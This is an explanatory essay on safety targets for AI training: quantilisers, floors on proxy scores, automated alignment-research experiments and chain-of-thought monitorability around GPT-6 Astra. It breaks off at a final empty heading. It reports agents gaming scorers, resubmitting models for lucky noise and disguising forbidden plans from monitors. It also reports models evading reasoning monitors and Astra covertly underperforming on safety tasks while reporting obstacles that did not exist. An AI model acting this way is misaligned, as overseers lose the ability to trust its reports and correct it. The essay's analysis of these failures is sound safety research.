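A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its baseline. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance under the baseline, the quantiliser can make it at most ten times as likely, or 1%. A policy that only has to keep its KL divergence below 2.3 could raise the probability to 43%. The quantiliser is safer because it limits the increase for every action, whereas a KL limit applies only to an average over actions.

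Setting a floor on a proxy score and then choosing at random among the candidates above it is a form of quantilisation. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the developer that picked at random among candidates above the average proxy score was using q = 0.5. Lowering q to 0.1 would raise the average true quality from 0.56 to about 1.24, below the 1.77 for the best of 100. With the heavy-tailed errors, q = 0.1 gives an average true quality of about 0.7, compared with about 0.3 for the best of 100.

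The guarantee is only as good as the baseline, and even a tenfold increase in a serious risk may be unacceptable. The limit on risk also loosens when the agent quantilises each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three actions in a row, each with a baseline probability of 1 in 100. The baseline risk is one in a million, but with q at 0.1 each action could become ten times as likely, raising the risk to as much as 1 in 1,000. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the tenfold limit, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The baseline can also drift. If developers used the quantiliser's behaviour as the baseline for a new one, then repeated this, the third quantiliser's expected harm could be 1,000 times that of the original baseline.

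### Agents that aim at a range

SatisfIA, a research project that began publishing its designs in 2024, replaces the score an agent would maximise with an aspiration. An aspiration is a goal stated as a constraint on outcomes, such as making between 95 and 105 units of a product on average. Unlike a floor, this range has an upper limit, so the agent has no reason to take extreme measures to produce more.

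At each step, the agent uses a model of the world to work out which results would still be achievable after each action. Suppose one action leads to 80 units on average and another to 130. The agent can aim for an average of 100 by choosing the second action with a probability of 40% and the first otherwise. It then sets a new target for the next step, adjusting for good or bad luck so far. When several combinations of actions would meet the target, it chooses between them using general safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the surroundings.

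A dangerous plan can have an acceptable average result. If the aspiration is an average of 100 units, a gamble with a 1% chance of 10,000 units and a 99% chance of none meets it. The aspiration may therefore also have to limit the spread of results, and someone must know which limits to set. The designs also assume an accurate model of the world and a hand-written decision procedure. This excludes most current AI agents, in which a single trained network makes the decisions. In 2024, SatisfIA described its work as exploratory, with tests in simple simulated environments.

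### Ten alignment failures and a score with a built-in floor

An experiment from August 2026 combined maximisation with floors. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report work from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to make small open language models safer. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress.

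In each round, an agent read earlier results and published research, then described a new training method and wrote a program for it. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or the output of a stronger model. Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the trained model and posted its score for the other agents to see.

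For each failure, the agents optimised three to five public benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

c = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

The total was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If it made no progress on the third, or regressed, it would score zero. The score therefore set a floor at each benchmark's baseline, with no margin, and rewarded gains above it.

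The table gives the best result for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it.

| Failure | Behaviour | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it holds to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
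| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
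| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

In 63% of the training methods, the agents also used softer protection for the model's general abilities, by adding a KL penalty towards the original model or mixing in ordinary training data. In a separate test on sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap when the agents could construct any data they liked. Allowing them to add a KL term raised this to 18.7%. Agents could use the term both to keep the model close to the original and to make it answer a pressured question as it would have answered the plain one.

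### What the capability check let through

A method also had to pass a check on general ability. The researchers gave each model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that tested whether it could follow exact instructions. They disqualified a method if, on any of these three tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

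This is an especially lenient "no significant regression" rule. Suppose the original model follows 60% of the instructions correctly. With 200 prompts, each interval extends nearly 7 points in either direction, so the trained model can lose more than 13 points before the intervals separate. A direct test of the difference would detect a fall of about 10 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check could not detect any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and that it rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

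The winning methods used up much of that margin. Instruction-following fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking, which had the best safety result. General knowledge stayed level or improved in eight of the ten. Some of these drops may be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why instruction-following fell in all ten.

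The check also covered only three abilities. Chen and colleagues warn that their methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure, and Anthropic repeats this caveat in its summary. For example, a model trained to resist pressure from users might have become worse at accepting a valid correction in a long conversation, which mathematics problems would not reveal.

### A floor on over-refusal

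In two larger runs, the agents improved GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each run used 12 agents for a week and covered ten safety categories at once, including deception, help with causing harm, self-harm and child safety. The score came from Petri, an automated audit in which one language model tests another in invented scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

The original scoring rule would not have worked here, because a single kind of harm with little room for improvement could have reduced every total to zero. The researchers instead multiplied the share of harms that improved by the geometric mean of those improvements. A method could now score well while making one harm worse, so they moved the floor out of the score and into a set of separate checks. Chen and colleagues rejected a model if it was measurably worse than the untrained one in any of these ways:

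- It produced more incoherent text, which a judge would rate as harmless.
- It showed more signs of recognising the audit.
- It did worse on any of the ten kinds of harm.
- It refused more harmless requests.

The over-refusal check had the largest effect, accounting for 69 of the 73 rejections in the run on GLM-4-32B. The agents' highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check scored 21.6, so the limit on over-refusal more than halved the measured safety gain. It is less clear whether it reduced real safety by as much, because a model can easily do well in such an audit by refusing more.

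Both winning models barely passed the refusal limit. On the refusal scale, where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the untrained GLM model scored 1.011, and a new model failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024. The winner scored 1.047, and the lower end of its interval was 1.024. In the other run, the winner passed by 0.001. The theory predicts this pattern when a floor restricts the maximised score, and it means that the winners probably refuse slightly more than the models they came from.

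The check on individual harms rarely rejected anything, although small regressions were common. In the GLM run, 135 of 340 models did worse than the original on helping with harm, but the check rejected only two models for a regression on any of the ten harms. Both winning models improved on all ten.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. These figures cover only the ten failures that the study measured.

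### Tests the agents never saw

A method that raises a benchmark score may not make a model safer, so the researchers held back another benchmark for each failure. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it on a larger model and in Petri audits. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and did better than the untrained model in almost every audit.

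Requiring progress on several benchmarks seems to have been important. When the agents optimised only one test of prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It also did well on one other test, but closed only −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two more. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and the winners showed almost no average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised. Optimising a single benchmark also rewarded refusal. On one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

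The Petri audits also suggest that the last part of the optimisation brought little benefit. The researchers audited methods from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. For deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method at the tenth percentile 7.0, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. If this held generally, a developer could get most of the benefit from a moderate target and avoid the risks of extreme scores. But with only four methods audited for each failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

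The lowest-ranked method for deception scored 8.1 in the audit, significantly worse than no training. Its geometric mean was above zero, so it had improved on every benchmark and met the non-retrogression constraint on every proxy. It still made the model more deceptive in open-ended conversations.

### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed an average of 20%.

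These figures don't compare the two on equal terms. Each researcher had up to eight hours to describe an idea, which other people then implemented. The researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't improve on it. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to chance. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the top score would still have been about 2.6 standard errors too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which may reflect the limit of one attempt as much as the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

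### How often the agents cheated

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded them. Some cases involved more than one kind:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model and hoped that noise would raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
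- In 10 cases, it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor.
- In 8 cases, it disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer.

The most common trick was to exploit measurement error deliberately. It was also the only one that worked, though just one resubmitted model reached the top three for its failure and none became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because the monitor could miss cheating that left no clear trace in an agent's reasoning or code. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

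### The earlier study in which agents gamed the scorer

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a similar search with a single score and no capability floor. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered. It was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

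Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But the agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On programming, where the task was to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result. Another approach was to identify which language model had written each program, because some models wrote correct programs more often.

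The agents could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked, and they used this to pick out lucky random seeds. Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict limit on submissions, such as ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed the cheating. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

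Even the legitimate methods did not always work in other settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The August study appears to have had less trouble with cheating, but how much the floors contributed is unclear. Its agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, which made it harder to extract answers from the scorer, and a monitor approved their code beforehand. They also ran on a newer model and worked on different problems. The August study's single-benchmark runs are better evidence. In those runs, the researchers kept the capability and over-refusal checks and removed only the requirement to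 improve on several benchmarks, and the agents' gains mostly failed to carry over to other tests.

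## Should the readability of a model's reasoning be preserved or increased?

In the experiments with automated researchers, a monitor searched the agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the agents are doing. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. Researchers disagree about which kind of target to set for it: some want developers to keep it from falling while they train models for other purposes, and others want to train models specifically to increase it.

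### Why written reasoning helps oversight

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and its training mostly rewards the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why the chain of thought may reveal misconduct.

One reason is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, which passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token. A long series of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore pass through the chain of thought, much as a person doing long division writes down the intermediate results.

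The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they could do the task without it. For example, some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their reward functions.

Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will catch misconduct. A model might use words in a sense people can't decode, or write out only harmless reasoning and do the harmful part in its internal calculations. Korbak and colleagues think pretraining on human text makes the reasoning understandable by default. But if a task doesn't require written reasoning, they don't count a harmless-looking chain of thought as strong evidence of safety.

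Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Actions reveal least when a model deliberately does badly on a test, since the result looks the same as a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes tests in which a second model answers questions about what the first one did. The second model sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form is

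(share of misconduct flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

### The case for preserving it

Korbak and colleagues regard monitorability as a fortunate result of current training methods that could easily disappear. More reinforcement learning that rewards only results may let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewards for shorter reasoning may remove steps that a monitor needs. Pressure to make answers look good can affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. New architectures may let models reason at length without writing anything. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct.

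Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability degrades, a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. This is close to a non-retrogression constraint with the earlier checkpoint as the baseline. However, they set no margin, and they ask developers to weigh monitorability against other evidence instead of treating any fall as disqualifying.

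They have two reasons for not making the rule strict. Supervising the reasoning directly might make a model much better aligned but slightly less monitorable, and they accept that a developer could justify that trade-off. A firm commitment to protect chains of thought in their present form might also block better safety methods. They add that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting.

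A developer may find it hard to tell whether a gain in alignment justifies a loss of monitorability, because the evidence about alignment often comes from the monitor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, producing 180 reports. Its successor misbehaves just as often, but the monitor catches only 45% of cases, so reports fall to 90 even though behaviour hasn't improved. To justify the loss of monitorability, the developer needs evidence of better alignment that doesn't depend on the same monitor.

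### The case for increasing it

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that preserving readability is not enough. Ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a highly rewarded answer, so the chain of thought need not retain information that only a monitor would use. They propose a separate stage of training to add that information, just as developers already train models to be helpful and safe.

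One way to make a model's reasoning more readable is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains. The method also requires developers to decide in advance which kinds of misconduct to look for. Anwar and colleagues' own objective rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, whatever the output is, and uses no monitor or labels.

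Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. The objective is based on the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about O for somebody who already knows X. To estimate it, the model responds to the same prompt n times. The reward for the i-th response is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

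where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term is high if the output was likely after its own chain of thought. The second is high if the output was also likely after the other chains of thought.

Suppose a model answers a question twice, once with "yes" and once with "no", each a single token. If "yes" is 90% likely after the first chain of thought and 10% likely after the second, its average probability is 50%. The reward for the first response is then log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "yes" is 50% likely after either chain of thought, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer.

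An average of these rewards could rise just because the clearest reasoning became clearer. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the average of only the lowest fraction α of rewards. Suppose four responses earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and α is 0.75, the value in most of their experiments. The objective is then the average of the lowest three rewards, about 0.23. Raising the best reward from 0.9 to 1.3 would lift the ordinary average from 0.4 to 0.5 but leave the objective unchanged. At this setting, the method ignores only differences within the most informative quarter of responses, so it targets the worst reasoning less narrowly than the idea might suggest.

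The full problem is to

maximise the average of the lowest α of the rewards, subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

Here D is the χ² divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the new model's and the reference model's outputs after the same chain of thought. The method is therefore a constrained maximisation. During training, a controller increases the weight on the constraint when D exceeds ε and reduces it when D is below ε. This weight is like the adjustable weight λ that can replace a floor.

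The χ² limit is stricter than a KL limit for rare outputs. In the earlier example, where a disaster occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's answers, a KL divergence of 1 allowed that rate to rise to about 22%, while a χ² divergence of 1 allows at most about 3.3%.

Anwar and colleagues compare outputs after the same reasoning so that the model can't easily give familiar words a new private meaning. But this constraint doesn't control which chains of thought the model writes. Monitorability can therefore improve either because the model's reasoning reveals more about the same behaviour, or because both the reasoning and the behaviour change.

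Mutual information is itself a proxy, and a model might raise it without becoming more candid. If a sales assistant ends its reasoning with "I will say the product is safe", its answer becomes easy to predict, but a monitor doesn't learn that the assistant knows about a defect. The χ² limit wouldn't prevent this, since the reference model would probably give the same answer after the same sentence.

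### What the training recovered

In their main experiment, Anwar and colleagues first reduced gpt-oss-120b's monitorability by training it to reason more briefly, which makes a model cheaper to run. They then applied their method. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether an unaided person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

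On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps of compression and to 3.480 after 200. Later training recovered 56.3% of this drop while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. Both stages used GPQA questions, and the gains were smaller on two other tests, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) and AIME (competition mathematics). The table's post-recovery scores are calculated from the reported percentages.

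| Test | Original | After compression | After recovery | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.794 | 3.480 | 3.657 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 3.908 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 3.685 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

A floor at the original GPQA score with no margin would rule out both the compressed model and the repaired one, so the developer would have to keep the original and accept its longer reasoning. A margin of 0.2 would rule out the compressed model but allow the repaired one. Training for monitorability can therefore help a developer meet a floor, as well as serve as an alternative to one.

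Another experiment shows the effect of limiting how far the model departs from the reference model. It began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that often cheated on programming tasks without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor then read only the reasoning.

| Model | Answers that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
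| Trained without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Trained with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the model wrote more than twice as many correct programs and the monitor raised far fewer false alarms. But more cheating remained, and the monitor caught less of it. Undetected cheating made up about 17% of all answers with the limit and about 5% without it.

In a customer service test, staying close to the reference model also preserved some of its bad behaviour, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments. The starting model denied known product defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations. Training with the limit reduced this to 24.5%, while training without it eliminated the denials.

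### A language model as judge

The compression result depends on ratings from a judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Training never used those ratings, so the model could not learn to game them, which is an important protection against Goodhart's law. But the judge may still make the same error when rating all the models. The repaired model writes longer reasoning than the compressed one, so a judge that rates longer reasoning higher would overstate the recovery.

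A judge that reads only text also can't tell whether the reasoning affected the answer. Anwar and colleagues tested for an effect by generating new continuations from different points in a chain of thought and measuring whether adding a passage changed the probability of the chain's final answer. On GPQA, 41.9% of the original model's chains contained at least one passage with a clear effect. Compression reduced this to 37.4%, and recovery brought it back to 41.9%. This pattern matches the judge's results, but the 95% intervals for the compressed model (30.8% to 43.9%) and the recovered model (34.8% to 49.0%) overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

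Tests with working monitors provide better support. Anwar and colleagues trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, which nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor, on three sets of harmful requests. Two language models then read parts of its reasoning and predicted whether its reply would be safe. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on safe and unsafe replies, where guessing would score 50%) rose in all six comparisons. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, the weaker monitor improved from 60.5% to 70.2%, which still leaves many errors.

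Longer reasoning can also be harder to monitor. On a set of ethical questions, the method lengthened the average chain of reasoning from 32.7 to 61.4 sentences, while the share of passages with a clear effect on the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from models with artificially created faults. They don't yet know whether the method would work on faults that arise naturally in stronger agents, or whether its benefits would survive further training.

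### The fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Most of the decline from GPT-5.6 Sol came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed for the longer ones, although Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the tests.

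Whether Astra would pass a floor set at GPT-5.6 Sol's level depends on the measure. Astra scored lower with monitors that read only the reasoning and generally lower with those that saw everything, but higher with those that saw only actions. Some of the improvement with action-only monitors means little. In one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation that OpenAI had instructed it to hide. A developer could also set the floor for reasoning chains of equal length, but this would exclude the main cause of the decline, which is Astra's shorter reasoning. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

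OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Low controllability is desirable because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this weakness as reassuring. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

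Astra also needs written reasoning less. Transformer reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model solved mathematics problems without writing any reasoning that would take a human expert about half an hour. This is about ten times as long as experts need for the problems GPT-5.6 Sol could solve that way.

The evidence does not show that monitoring has stopped working. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a task inside unrelated text, so monitors should still have an advantage when a task requires long reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI released Astra partly because it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment tests. Korbak and colleagues had allowed for a similar trade of monitorability for alignment, but they described a small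 loss of monitorability, and OpenAI called this one substantial. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI when it released Astra, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

A later finding concerned covert underperformance, the kind of misconduct that is hardest to recognise from a model's actions. According to a report by OpenAI researchers, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra had abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag it. In a controlled test with matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the marking criteria when the task appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be capabilities research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.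 He suggested that the model may consider such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company has tried to avoid supervising the reasoning process since its first reasoning models. He attributes the decline in readability to other causes: reasoning now mixes with tool use and communication that developers have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

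OpenAI's November 2026 study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, supports part of this account. Models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text before post-training or had certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

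These findings weaken the simplest preservation view, that developers can protect monitorability by leaving the reasoning alone. OpenAI largely did this, and monitorability still fell. A developer could still use a floor to decide when to stop, but would need an active method to get back above it. OpenAI is looking for training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment, which Anwar and colleagues claim to offer. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

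### Pachocki's limit

At Astra's launch event, Pachocki said that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level", according to Transformer. He added, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." This commitment sets a minimum and a consequence for falling below it, but Transformer pointed out that the level was unclear.

OpenAI's written version is weaker. In the system card's section on the future of monitorability, the company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. That exception would let monitorability fall past the limit if another method could replace it. The word "further" also suggests that OpenAI measures from Astra's level, so the baseline would already include the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither this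 passage nor Pachocki's essay, published three days after the launch, gives a figure or names a test. Pachocki writes only that OpenAI will withhold scaling "as needed", and in the system card OpenAI promised more detail in the coming months.

The next measurements showed no recovery. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

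OpenAI didn't necessarily break Pachocki's promise by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. He promised to withhold further scaling, not to block a release, and the new results may be above whatever level he had in mind. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the test, the baseline and the margin. If OpenAI later trains its models to regain monitorability, it will need to measure the recovery with a test that it did not use in training.

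## How do developers and regulators use baselines when they decide on a release?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the company did not require Astra to match Sol on every safety property. It still used Sol as the main comparison for Astra's alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed from GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra despite some regressions.

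### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. A model could try to solve each task or attack the security infrastructure around it. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI adds to its products.

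Another comparison used more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In simulations of this kind, OpenAI has different models continue from the same point in a recorded session, while another language model imitates the tools' replies. Both models are given the same work, so the comparison is fairer than one based on whatever users asked each one.

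Astra's score for hateful content fell on requests that combined text and images. OpenAI noted that the regression was not statistically significant, which is an example of the lenient "no significant regression" rule.

Sol was also a weak baseline for measuring overstepping, because OpenAI had found it more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. If, for example, GPT-5.5 overstepped in 1% of tasks, Sol in 4% and Astra in 2%, Astra would overstep half as often as Sol but twice as often as GPT-5.5.

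Readers can't easily detect baseline drift by comparing OpenAI's reports. OpenAI warns that scores from different reports are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. It therefore publishes new scores for the older models next to those of the new one, but this leaves outsiders without a continuous record.

### Retesting known jailbreaks

As part of its regression testing, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on Astra. It also had its newest automated attackers look for new ones.

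For part of this work, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts about biological weapons, violence and cyberattacks. Attacker models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data, so the test could show whether Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on.

Testing both models on prompts that the old model failed exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each complies with its own random 1% of harmful prompts. If a developer tests both on 100 prompts that the old model complied with, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 99%. OpenAI says to expect lower scores from earlier models for this reason. The bias matters less if the developer only wants to know whether old jailbreaks still work.

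OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could adapt to its answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is much stricter than an average. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, the average rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, a model with the lower rate would resist 100 in a row about 2% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 81% of the time.

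Passing a regression test is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has thought of. A developer also has to keep the test's prompts out of the training data, or the new model may pass because it has learned the answers.

### Is Astra better aligned, or just better on these tests?

OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol, a broader claim than saying it scored higher. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how the test based on the Hugging Face incident related to training. The more closely a test resembles the training, the less it shows about how the model behaves in new situations. The revision also says that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

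The comparison on 54,000 tasks may overstate the improvement from Sol to Astra because it counts flags. Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, more of Astra's misconduct may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI researchers later found that Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research, mostly in sessions that the monitors did not flag.

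Results from several kinds of test favoured Astra, including some that used attackers unlike those in its training. OpenAI later compared a test with real use and found that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in practice. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Astra was better than Sol at respecting explicit restrictions and staying within its authorised scope. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that, at the launch, Pachocki acknowledged remaining uncertainty about how a new model behaves once released.

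Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI had to judge that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Beating Sol was not a formal condition, and a model could be much better than its predecessor and still fail the safeguards requirement.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

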